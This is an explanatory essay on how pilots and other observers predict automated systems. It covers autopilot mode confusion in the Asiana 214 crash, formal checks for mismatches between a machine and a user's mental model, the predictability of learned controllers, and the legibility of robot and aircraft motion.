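An autopilot has a limited number of modes, and written rules determine when it switches between them. Suppose an airliner is climbing to 10,000 feet. A climb mode holds the selected speed, a capture mode takes over near 10,000 feet and levels the aircraft off, and an altitude-hold mode keeps it there. The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of each pilot's main display, shows the name of the current mode. The pilot reads the name, recalls the rule and expects the aircraft to level off.

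The autopilot has a mode m from a short list and computes its commands as u = g_m(x), where x stands for the inputs. A transition rule m′ = T(m, x, e) gives the next mode after an event e, such as a button press. To forecast what the autopilot will do in a mode, pilots need only a rough idea of g_m, such as "altitude hold keeps the altitude." T is harder to learn because some transitions happen without any action by the pilot, and others depend on conditions that are easy to overlook.

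*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and difficulty in prediction. All three contributed to a 2013 crash at San Francisco.

### The autothrottle on Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall in front of the runway while approaching San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

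The captain at the controls was still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high, so at about 1,500 feet he selected flight level change mode, expecting it to reduce thrust and steepen the descent. This mode takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. Less than a minute earlier he had selected 3,000 feet in case of a go-around, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into hold mode, which leaves the thrust where the pilot sets it and does not control speed.

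The 777's autothrottle also has a "wake-up" feature that engages it when the aircraft gets too slow. Cox's *Automation exceptions and flight path management* gives the threshold as 8 knots below the reference landing speed (132 knots on this flight). Wake-up does not work in hold mode. The table compares the autothrottle's behaviour with the captain's beliefs, as he described them to investigators.

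| Event | What the autothrottle did | What the captain expected |
|---|---|---|
| He selected flight level change with 3,000 feet set | Added thrust to climb | Reduce thrust to descend |
| He pulled the levers to idle | Entered hold and stopped controlling speed | Resume controlling speed |
| Speed fell below the selected 137 knots | Nothing | Add thrust |
| Speed fell below 124 knots | Nothing | Wake up and restore 137 knots |

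The captain noticed the first mismatch immediately because the nose rose. The second had no visible effect for about 40 seconds, since the aircraft was too fast and he wanted the engines at idle anyway. Then the speed fell below 137 knots. According to Cox, who worked on the investigation, another 28 seconds passed before anyone advanced the levers. By then the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away.

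The annunciator had shown the change to hold, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the 10-second annunciation, according to the NTSB's William Bramble in Rosenkrans (2015), *Lasting Impact*. The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed, and the captain took at least 24. Bramble attributed this partly to their belief that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, which affected where they looked. A false sense of predictability therefore appears to have reduced monitoring in a real accident.

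Reading "HOLD" might not have been enough, because few crews seem to have known that this mode disabled wake-up. FlightGlobal reported that an FAA test pilot flying a Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, told investigators that he had not understood the feature either. An Asiana instructor had warned his students, including this captain, about it, but the airline had not added the warning to its manuals.

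The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. After the autopilot disconnects, switching off both flight directors (which show pilots how to steer) returns the autothrottle to speed mode, an effect Boeing's crew manuals did not mention. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the crew switched off each flight director, but never had both off at the same time.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's handling of the descent, their monitoring and their late go-around, along with the captain's unintended deactivation of speed control. It listed the complexity of the automation and inadequate descriptions of it among the contributing factors. It called for simpler design and better training, and its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA for guidance on making these interfaces more intuitive. At 1,500 feet, the most useful message for the captain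 would have been a forecast, such as "Autothrottle will not hold speed".

### The conditions that pilots forget

Like the Asiana captain, other pilots have misunderstood what was controlling the thrust. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip with several unusual events. When they had to abandon a take-off, 13 of the 20 did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he was following the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

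Some of the pilots who had been unaware of the autothrottle's role could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which people can recite but do not apply when they need it. The Asiana captain may have had the same problem, since his instructor had already told him about the exception. A written test at the end of training could miss this problem.

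Pilots also had trouble anticipating routine changes. Only five of the 20 knew when the annunciator would show that go-around mode was available. In another event, controllers told the pilots to leave the approach mode quickly to avoid a collision. Fourteen pilots believed that at least one ineffective method would work. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question to Earl Wiener's three: "How in the world did we get into that mode?"

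Denis Javaux of the University of Liège tried to explain why pilots know some rules and not others. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results* (Javaux, 1998), he wrote out the transition rules for just four modes of a Boeing 737 autopilot and found 44. He estimated that the whole system had well over a hundred. The operations manual was incomplete and sometimes wrong, so he also used the maintenance training manual, interviews and simulator sessions.

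He first tried counting mental steps. For example, one rule requires three conditions to be true. If each is as likely to be true as false, and the pilot stops checking at the first false one, the average number of checks is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75. This measure did not explain the gaps in pilots' knowledge, because it ignores how often pilots encounter each condition.

Frequency explained the gaps in pilots' knowledge better. Pilots tend to forget a condition that is almost always true when they use the rule. On this 737, pressing the altitude-hold switch levels the aircraft off unless the autopilot is already following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the descent to the runway. Pilots use the switch several times per flight but almost never on the glideslope, so many remember only that it levels the aircraft off. When a controller asks them to level off late in an approach, they press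 the switch repeatedly and nothing happens.

The abandoned take-off fits this pattern. Pilots usually practise it at high speed, where pulling the levers to idle also disconnects the autothrottle. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle stays connected and pushes the levers forward again if the pilot lets go. The Asiana captain's belief that the autothrottle was "always working" had also been right on nearly every flight.

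Javaux describes a second process, in which pilots notice a pattern shared by several rules and extend it to rules that break the pattern. This makes the rules easier to learn but hides the exceptions. Both processes make sense for someone who has to remember over a hundred rules. They imply that more flying will not necessarily correct a pilot's mental model, since ordinary flights keep confirming the simplified rule.

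His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He estimated the frequencies by interviewing instructors, a method he acknowledged was inaccurate, and he was mostly explaining errors that researchers had already observed. A study that Bramble cited gives some indirect support. Pilots in that study estimated that they had learned about 42% of what they knew about the autoflight system while flying the line, where they would rarely see the exceptions.

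### Searching for disagreements

Engineers can look for such mismatches before an aircraft enters service. Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion developed a method for doing so in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002) and applied it to an airliner's autopilot. They write two models, one of the machine and one of what the user believes about it, based on the display and manuals. A computer then runs both together.

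The search begins with the machine's starting state paired with the user's belief about that state. The computer applies every possible event to both models, records each new pair, and repeats this from the new pairs until no more appear. If the machine has M states and the user's model has U, there are at most M × U pairs, so the search must end. A pair is an error if the user's belief is wrong in a way that matters to the task.

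On the 737, one search path would start with the autopilot on the glideslope and the pilot aware of it. The pilot then presses the altitude-hold switch. In the simplified user model the aircraft is now in altitude hold, but in the machine model it is still descending on the glideslope. The computer would report this pair of states and the events leading to it. A similar search for the Asiana case would find the autothrottle in hold mode while the pilot believes it is protecting the speed.

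The results depend on a realistic user model. If engineers base the model on a complete and accurate manual, the search may find no errors even though real pilots will make them. Javaux's work suggests that a better test could be to delete from the user's rules every condition that is almost always true, then run the search with what remains. Each error it finds would be a candidate for extra training, a clearer display or a design change.

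Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, reversed the method to generate interfaces and user manuals from the machine model. Their procedure looks for the simplest description that is still correct for the user's task, merging only states that the user never needs to tell apart. On the 777, hold mode could not be merged with speed mode, because only speed mode protects the speed.

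### Taking the modes away

The approach network's pitch and thrust commands vary continuously with its inputs. The go-around is the only named state an annunciator could display. This could improve or worsen pilots' mental models.

The optimistic hypothesis is that removing modes would eliminate mode confusion. According to Behind Human Error's *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a mode error requires that the user lose track of the system's configuration and that the system interpret the same input differently in different configurations. The approach network has no internal configuration, so the same four inputs always produce the same commands, and pilots would have no transition rules to remember. If the network has learned to add thrust whenever the aircraft is slow, no earlier movement of a lever can disable that response.

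The pessimistic hypothesis is that the confusion would return in a form harder to recognise. The network may behave differently in different regions of its inputs, even though nobody has named the regions or knows where they are. Suppose that in light winds the network corrects a high approach by descending faster, but with a tailwind above 12 knots it prioritises speed and leaves the aircraft high. A pilot who has flown with it on calm days would expect the steeper descent, unaware that the tailwind had in effect switched the mode.

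Even small networks can have many regions. A common choice for the fixed function in each unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit in the first layer then divides the possible inputs in two. With four inputs, 64 units can produce at most

C(64,0) + C(64,1) + C(64,2) + C(64,3) + C(64,4) = 679,121

regions, and the second layer can divide these further. Inside each of the final regions the output follows one simple linear formula. Most of the boundaries would not matter to a pilot, because the output does not jump there and its slope may barely change. The number shows only that nobody could list the regions by hand, as Javaux listed his 44 rules.

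In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues examined neural networks trained to reproduce the advisories of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. They stated properties that the networks should have and used a solver to search for exceptions. One property was that if an intruder was at a very different height and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should either continue that advisory or declare the aircraft clear of conflict. The solver found a case in which the network did neither.

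This kind of search extends Degani and Heymann's idea to learned controllers. The user's model could be a rule from the training course, such as "the network continues if the airspeed is below 140 knots." The solver would look for any input in the operational design domain that meets the rule's condition but makes the go-around score exceed its threshold. The search should be feasible because the approach network has 128 hidden units, compared with 300 in each ACAS Xu network. It becomes much harder for large networks, especially those that process camera images.

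The optimistic hypothesis also depends on the network having no memory. Some learned controllers keep an internal state that summarises past events, which helps them estimate what they can't measure directly, such as a developing gust. The same instrument readings can then lead to different commands, and mode confusion in the strict sense becomes possible again. The state is a list of unnamed numbers, so pilots could not look it up as they can hold mode.

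No published experiment appears to have given pilots the same flying task with a moded autopilot and a modeless network. The first hypothesis is sound for a memoryless network, but it rules out only one cause of surprise. Pilots could still be surprised for other reasons, and how often would depend on how sharply the network's behaviour changes in the conditions they meet. MCAS is a warning because pilots had no name for the region in which it acted, and lacking one did not help them.

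### What pilots could learn instead

A pilot could learn the network's goals, the limits it never exceeds, how its commands change with the inputs, and where it fails. Goals are the easiest to teach, but they can mislead pilots about what the network takes into account, as in the wet runway case. The experimental evidence is better for trends in the commands and for failures.

Psychologists study how people learn trends by showing them examples of how one quantity depends on another and asking them to predict new cases. Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel reported in 1997 that people extended straight-line relationships accurately beyond the examples, but made systematic errors on curves. In 2007 Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky passed relationships along chains of learners, each trained on the previous learner's answers. The chains usually ended with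 a rising straight line, whatever relationship they began with.

People therefore seem to expect smooth, nearly straight relationships. They would expect a network to add a little more thrust for each knot of lost speed, rather than do nothing for 5 knots and then add a lot. But these experiments used one input and one output, and the approach network has four inputs. A pilot may follow the trend in airspeed but miss a sharp change caused by airspeed and wind together.

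Engineers can require smoothness by limiting how fast an output may change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|.

Suppose the go-around score provably cannot rise by more than 0.05 per knot of airspeed. If the score is 0.55, the threshold is 0.75 and nothing else changes, the airspeed must rise by at least 4 knots before the network commands a go-around. A display could show this margin without explaining how the network calculated the score.

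A smoother controller does not always perform worse, though it may respond too gently when a sharp response is right. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Siddharth Mysore and colleagues (2021) penalised a drone controller during training when its commands changed abruptly over time or between similar inputs. On a real quadrotor, this cut power consumption by almost 80%, because the unpenalised controller had been wasting energy on rapid changes in motor commands. Mysore and colleagues did not test whether people could predict the smoother controller better.

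In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn where a system fails. Online workers inspected objects that differed in features such as shape and colour, and an AI called Marvin recommended a decision on each. Workers could accept the recommendation or work out the answer by a safe method that earned nothing. Accepting correct advice earned them 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice lost them 16 cents. Nobody told the workers in advance when Marvin would fail, so they had to learn this from feedback.

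Marvin, the AI, was right 80% of the time. A worker who accepted all its recommendations would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average, and one who accepted none would also earn 0. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin failed would earn 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents. At the same accuracy, any gain from working with the AI thus depended on the worker's mental model of its errors.

Workers did better when a short rule described the errors (for example, "Marvin is wrong about blue squares") than when the rule had many conditions. They also did better when Marvin failed consistently in those cases. More features made the task harder because workers had more possible rules to consider. By the same reasoning, an approach network that failed only in tailwinds above 15 knots would be easier to supervise than one with the same number of failures in scattered combinations of wind, speed and height.

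The workers saw an error in about one object out of five and received immediate feedback, whereas a crew might fly for years before seeing the network fail. Rejecting Marvin's advice was also always safe, but taking over from a network at 100 feet is not always safe. Engineers would therefore have to find the failure boundary, and pilots would need instructors to teach it to them.

Teaching people how a system works is not a substitute. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other group's video also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding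 the assistant made people trust it too much.

This result should be treated with caution because a pilot study with eight people had the opposite result. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked contained errors, compared with 22% for the others. Catching a spelling mistake also depends more on knowing English than on knowing how the assistant works. Still, the main experiment agrees with the apartment-price study, in which people who saw the model's formula corrected its worst mistakes less. For the approach network, an hour spent practising the approaches it handles badly is likely to be more useful than an hour spent studying its layers and weights.

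### Putting structure back

Designers can put learned components inside ordinary modes, as a compromise between a conventional autopilot and a network with no structure. The approach network could be split into one network for the descent and one for the go-around, with a written rule for switching between them at 300 feet. The annunciator would show which network was active, and pilots would know the most important transition in advance. The drawback is that the go-around boundary would be fixed, so training could no longer improve it. The written rule could also acquire exceptions, and pilots would forget them as they forget those of today's autopilots.

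The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew a version of this arrangement between 28 May and 3 June 2025. A Gripen E fighter made three flights with Helsing's AI agent Centaur, which manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire. The pilot handed control to Centaur much as one engages an autopilot mode. The Gripen E keeps its flight-critical software separate from its tactical software. A label such as "Centaur engaged" shows who has control, but it would not help a pilot predict the aircraft's next turn.

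A drone from Delft University of Technology that beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 had much less structure. Its neural network sent commands directly to the motors instead of passing targets to a conventional controller, which let it fly closer to its physical limits. Nobody on board had to anticipate its actions or take over, so the team could pursue speed even if that made the drone less predictable. Designers of a passenger aircraft with a supervising pilot could not give up predictability so easily.

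Another option is to distil the network into a decision tree and use the tree to fly the aircraft. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama (2018) developed a method for this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They let the tree act, record what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and retrain the tree on those actions, giving most weight to situations where a wrong action does the most harm. Their tree for the video game Pong achieved a perfect score.

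A tree that flies the aircraft is a completely faithful explanation, because it is the controller. But the Pong tree had several hundred nodes, far too many for a pilot to memorise. A tree small enough to learn might fly worse, and its commands would jump whenever an input crossed a branch threshold. If the original network keeps control and the tree serves only as a guide, the aircraft flies as well as before, but the tree no longer matches the controller exactly. With 98% agreement and two decisions a second, the tree and the network would disagree about seven times on average during a three-minute approach (360 × 0.02). These disagreements would probably cluster near the go-around boundary, where pilots most need the guide to be right.

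Engineers can also label a network's behaviour without changing the network. In *Graying the Black Box*, Tom Zahavy, Nir Ben-Zrihem and Shie Mannor (2016) grouped the internal activity of networks that played Atari games and found that some groups matched recognisable tactics. For the approach network, an algorithm might find one group in which the network mostly corrects height and another in which it mostly corrects speed. The annunciator could then show "HEIGHT" or "SPEED".

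Such labels could be more dangerous than no labels. On a conventional autopilot, the mode determines which rule applies. The network does not use the labels to compute its commands, so "SPEED" would only mean that its behaviour resembles other cases in that cluster. Engineers also choose the number of clusters and their boundaries. Pilots would treat the labels as real modes and expect firm rules. Before displaying them, a manufacturer should use the forecasting test to check that they improve predictions, particularly near cluster boundaries.

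A policy summary teaches pilots about the network before the flight by showing how it acts in a small set of situations. Sandy Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, chose situations where the system considered its choice of action especially important. In their user studies, people who saw these were better able to decide whether to use the system and when to take control. One way to measure importance is the gap between the best and worst actions,

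I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward, as before. In the reward-decomposition example, going around scored +3 and continuing +2, so the gap was only 1. A situation with values of +3 and −40 would have a gap of 43 and belong in the summary.

Summaries do not affect how the aircraft flies, but they reflect the system's mistakes. If the network wrongly rates landing and going around as equally good in a gusting tailwind, the gap between the two ratings will be close to zero, and the summary will leave out the situation pilots most need to know about. Engineers should add situations where tests found errors to the summary, whatever importance the network gives them.

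Hard envelopes give the operator the firmest expectation of how the automation will behave. Separate software, simple enough to verify fully, enforces them by blocking any command that would take the aircraft outside fixed limits. Ribeiro and colleagues propose a related certification requirement that a reinforcement-learning agent must not output forbidden actions or combine permitted ones into a sequence that leads to an undesirable state. Pilots could then rule out some behavior even if they could not predict exactly what the network would do.

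The drawback depends on where the limits are. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), Asiana's procedures limited the descent rate to 1,000 feet per minute below 1,000 feet. On a three-degree path, an envelope with this limit would not interfere below a ground speed of about 189 knots. But it would prevent the network from diving back to the path after getting too high, so the network would have to go around more often, including on some approaches from which it could have landed safely.

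An envelope also introduces a mode, because the aircraft follows one rule when the network is unconstrained and another when a limit applies. The display should show when a limit is active, and pilots need to know which conditions switch the protection off. The 777's wake-up feature was a limit of this kind, meant to keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The Asiana captain relied on it without knowing that hold mode disabled it.

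## Legible and predictable motion, from robots to aircraft

Tower controllers and the pilots of other aircraft have to judge what the approach network will do next from how its aircraft moves. Roboticists have studied the same problem in people who work beside robots and found that the most efficient movement is often not the easiest to interpret.

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that earlier researchers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. For example, if two bottles stand close together and a robot arm reaches straight for the right-hand one, someone who knew the goal would expect that path, but anyone else could not tell which bottle it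 was reaching for until late in the movement. If the arm first swings out to the right, its goal becomes clear sooner, but its path is less predictable.

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compared the difference between predictable and legible motion to handwriting. People write diaries in their usual quick hand but write more carefully when someone else has to read the page. "Predictable" in the paper refers only to the path toward a goal the observer already knows, which is narrower than an operator being able to forecast a system's next action.

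### The mathematics of an early turn

The theory assumes that observers expect efficient movement. Each path ξ has a cost C[ξ], which might stand for distance, time or fuel, and the probability that an observer gives to a path falls exponentially with its cost:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C[ξ]).

Each additional unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely, so the most predictable path to a known goal is the one with the lowest cost.

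To infer an unknown goal, the observer reasons in the other direction. Suppose the aircraft has flown from its starting point S to a point Q. For each possible goal G, the observer considers how much the path so far has added to the cheapest possible trip:

Δ_G = C[ξ_S→Q] + V_G(Q) − V_G(S),

where V_G(q) is the lowest cost of reaching G from point q. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal,

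P(G | ξ_S→Q) = exp(−Δ_G) P(G) / Σ exp(−Δ_G′) P(G′),

where P(G) is the probability that the observer gave to G beforehand and the sum runs over all the goals.

Suppose an aircraft is heading for the left of two parallel runways, and an observer who has heard no radio calls thinks it is equally likely to land on either. The excess costs Δ below are invented.

| Path so far | Excess cost if going left | Excess cost if going right | Probability of left |
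|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly direct | 0.2 | 1.2 | 73% |
| Exaggerated early turn to the left | 0.5 | 2.5 | 88% |

For the direct path, the calculation is e^−0.2 / (e^−0.2 + e^−1.2) = 0.819 / 1.120 = 0.73. With equal prior probabilities, the result depends only on the difference between the two excess costs, which the early turn doubles from 1.0 to 2.0. The turn is a less efficient way to reach the left runway but a much worse way to reach the right one.

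An early hint is worth more than a late one, so Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal G* over time, with more weight on the beginning:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

A simple weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. For a four-minute approach, readings after one, two and three minutes would have weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the direct path gave probabilities of 73%, 85% and 99%, it would score about 81%. An early turn that gave 88%, 95% and 99% would score about 92%. Roboticists still use this score. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses it in work on adjusting how strongly a robot's movements express its goal.

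### Tests with robot arms

In the original experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some viewers were told the goal, imagined the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it. They rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher than the legible ones on a 7-point scale. The other viewers were not told the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation in the responses.

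The theory failed in one respect, as viewers did not find HERB's direct reach more predictable than its exaggerated one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each described a different movement. One thought its hand was too big to pass the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The calculation depends on the observer and the engineer agreeing on which movements are efficient. Airline pilots probably agree more closely about an efficient approach than these viewers did about a robot's reach, but a passer-by watching a new kind of aircraft might not.

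With two goals, the formula can also keep raising a path's score as the swing widens, long after a real observer has begun to wonder whether the robot is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the path's cost, C[ξ] ≤ β, and looked for the best cap. In 297 usable responses to seven paths of the moving dot, legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected legibility to fall at higher values, but most people who saw the widest swing answered almost immediately, before the confusing part. Another 90 people then watched the first half of a path before answering. They were less confident at β = 320 than at 40, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

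A legible path helps only if someone can use the information. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When two cups stood close together, participants identified the right one 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. There was no difference when the cups were far apart, because a straight reach was already clear enough.

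The faster start did not significantly shorten the whole task. Some participants looked back at the robot to check their guess, which used up some of the time gained. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable, and some called it "direct" or "efficient", although it was neither. When 16 other people only had to say which movement they would have expected, about 70% chose the predictable one. Participants seem to have decided afterwards that they had expected the movement they found useful. Predictability ratings collected after a flight trial could be misleading for the same reason.

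### Drones, corridors and a robot dog

Small drones are a closer comparison with aircraft, but the evidence from them is mixed. Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2014), in *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers*, borrowed three techniques from film animation: curved paths, gradual changes of speed, and "anticipation", in which the drone first backs away from its target. In an online study, they showed 85 people videos of a simulated drone in a warehouse and asked them to stop each video once they knew where the drone was going. Gradual changes of speed improved the combined score for the speed and accuracy of people's answers, but anticipation lowered it, probably because the drone spent time flying the wrong way first. None of the techniques made answers significantly more accurate on any single manoeuvre.

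Szafir and colleagues then flew a real drone near 24 people, using the technique that had done best for each manoeuvre. Participants preferred the modified flights and felt safer, but the study did not test whether they could tell where the drone was going. In *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots* (2015), the same team later put light signals on two commercial drones. Three of the designs made observers both faster and more accurate at predicting where the drone would go than they were without a signal.

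Researchers have more recently studied what a movement should signal. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people repeatedly walk towards a wheeled robot in a corridor two metres wide. People needed to know on which side the robot would pass. Signalling its destination did not help, since it was obviously going to the far end. Goyal and colleagues measured how long before their closest approach the predicted gap between person and robot settled at a comfortable 0.8 metres or more. This happened 1.63 seconds ahead with the best controller, which exaggerated whichever passing side was emerging from both parties' movements, compared with 0.28 seconds when the robot signalled nothing and 0.08 seconds when it signalled its destination.

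A robot that chose its side at random and signalled it clearly also did well, at 1.22 seconds, so the benefit did not come only from following the local habit of passing on one side. In a second group of 45, who answered questions about a recording as they walked, the best controller again settled encounters earlier than the one without signals (2.35 seconds against 0.81), but these walkers did not rate the controllers differently. The timing measure was an exploratory addition, but results on the first study's main measure, how abruptly people changed speed, were also better when the robot signalled its passing side than when it signalled its destination.

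Gestures do much worse when compared with plain words. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people online short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them to pick what it would do next from six possible answers.

| Signal | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
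| Text on the robot | 88% |

Text such as "TURNING LEFT" nearly states the answer, and Cohen and colleagues caution that videos may make explicit signals seem more effective than they are. Speech and text would be less useful on a noisy street or from behind the robot. Even so, the gap is large, and adding body movement to an explicit signal did not raise accuracy further. Compared with no signal, body movement tripled accuracy but left people slightly less confident (4.2 against 4.7 on a 7-point scale).

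### Why aircraft have little room to exaggerate

No published experiment appears to have tested whether pilots or air traffic controllers infer an aircraft's goal sooner from legible manoeuvres. Any application to crewed aviation is therefore an inference from the mathematics and from studies of robots and small drones.

The pilots on board usually know the goal because they entered the route themselves. For them the efficient, expected path is the right one, and an exaggerated turn would look like a fault. The main exception is the go-around. At 600 feet the captain does not know whether the approach network will land or climb away, so in Dragan's terms there are two possible goals. But until its score passes the threshold, the network has not selected either goal, so its movements cannot show which one it will follow. Levelling off for five seconds could signal a possible go-around, but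 at a descent rate of 12 feet per second it would leave the aircraft 60 feet above its path. If the aircraft then landed, it would touch down more than 1,100 feet further along the runway unless it descended more steeply.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) covers a related case, in which a person steers a robot while the robot infers the person's goal and helps to reach it. Legible movement shows users which goal the robot has inferred, so they can stop steering sooner and let it finish. This reduced their effort by 47% in simulation and 27% on a physical robot. A pilot who shares the controls with a learned system might benefit similarly, but an airliner near the ground cannot leave the direct path as safely as a robot arm can.

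Controllers and other pilots may not know the aircraft's goal, and an exaggerated path would leave them less space. Suppose the aircraft in the runway example flies 10 degrees to the left of its direct path for 5 nautical miles, then 10 degrees to the right of it for another 5. The detour adds only about 4 seconds at 140 knots, but it takes the aircraft almost 5,300 feet to one side. When two aircraft approach parallel runways independently, American procedures require a zone at least 2,000 feet wide between them to be kept free of traffic. If the runways are 4,300 feet apart, each aircraft has 1,150 feet between its direct path and that zone. An aircraft returning from its detour at 10 degrees would reach the zone 28 seconds after crossing its direct path if it failed to straighten out, so a controller would have reason to worry.

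Two of Dragan and Srinivasa's other findings are also discouraging. With three goals side by side, the straight path to the middle one is already the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest the goal on that side. An aircraft bound for the middle of three parallel runways could therefore gain nothing by exaggerating its path. When there was an obstacle, the legible path passed closer to it than the efficient path did, to make clearer which of two goals the robot was heading for. If the obstacle is a hill or another aircraft, keeping a safe distance has to take priority over legibility.

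Energy and comfort also limit how an aircraft can use motion to show its intent. An airliner that steepened its descent to signal a landing would gain speed it might not be able to lose before the runway. Sharper turns are easier to see, but in a level turn at 45 degrees of bank passengers feel about 41% heavier than normal, compared with 10% at 25 degrees. A controller watching a screen would also miss much of the motion, because a typical airport radar updates about every five seconds, and in that time an aircraft in a standard turn changes its heading by 15 degrees.

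The largest obstacle may be the landing clearance. If a controller has cleared an aircraft to land on the right runway, the prior probability that it will go left is perhaps 1%. The exaggerated turn that made an uninformed observer 88% confident that the aircraft would go left would make this controller only about 7% confident. A controller who expects the aircraft to go right needs much stronger evidence to notice that it is going left, so an automatic alert would be more useful than a clearer turn.

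### Showing the path instead

A display that draws the planned path can replace a legible movement, since the purpose of both is to reveal the goal. The aircraft can then fly the efficient route, and the observer gets the information before the manoeuvre starts. Most airliners already show the crew their route on a map. The results with text, speech and lights suggest that an explicit signal would usually be clearer than a gesture. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes earlier work in which signalling through actions matters when the two parties have no explicit way to communicate. Radio, data links and displays make that situation rare in controlled airspace.

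A flight management system has a planned path to draw, but the approach network only turns the current inputs into the next command. Engineers would have to produce a path by simulation. They would feed the network's command into a model of the aircraft, compute where the aircraft would be a moment later, feed that back to the network, and repeat:

xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, f(xₖ; w)),

where F is the model of the aircraft and its surroundings. The result is a forecast and not a commitment. If the wind estimate is wrong by 5 knots, the predicted position will be off by about 250 feet after 30 seconds, even if everything else is right. A single crisp line would hide this, so the display should widen the line with distance or mark the point beyond which the forecast is unreliable. Near the go-around boundary it might have to draw two paths.

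A drawn path that the aircraft does not follow would be worse than an ambiguous turn, because observers would confidently expect the wrong motion. The manufacturer can check for this by comparing drawn and flown paths over thousands of simulated approaches, which is easier than checking an explanation. Finding out whether controllers can make good use of displayed plans requires separate experiments with controllers.

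### Where a readable manoeuvre could help

Gestures are most likely to matter when the other party has no suitable display and no time to talk. Two airliners with collision-avoidance systems exchange data so that one climbs while the other descends, and neither crew has to interpret the other's movements. But the pilot of a light aircraft without such a system can respond only to what is visible through the windscreen.

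Suppose an uncrewed aircraft flying at 80 knots is 2 nautical miles from this light aircraft, which is approaching head-on at 120 knots. They will meet in 36 seconds. If the uncrewed aircraft immediately turns 5 degrees to the right, it will be about 420 feet to the side when they pass. If it turns 20 degrees, it will be about 1,660 feet to the side, and the other pilot will have a better chance of noticing the turn. Exaggerating the turn increases separation here, unlike on the approach to parallel runways. The corridor experiments also suggest that the aircraft should signal the side on which it will pass rather than its destination. Under the rules of the air both aircraft should turn right, so an early right turn would confirm what the other pilot already expects.

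This inference is plausible but goes well beyond the evidence. The corridor robot moved at 0.33 metres per second, and the people near it could see its whole body. A pilot sees a distant aircraft as a speck and, if it is approaching head-on, may notice its wings tilt before it moves sideways. A reasonable first test would show pilots in a simulator oncoming aircraft that turn by different amounts, and record when the pilots can tell which side each will pass on.

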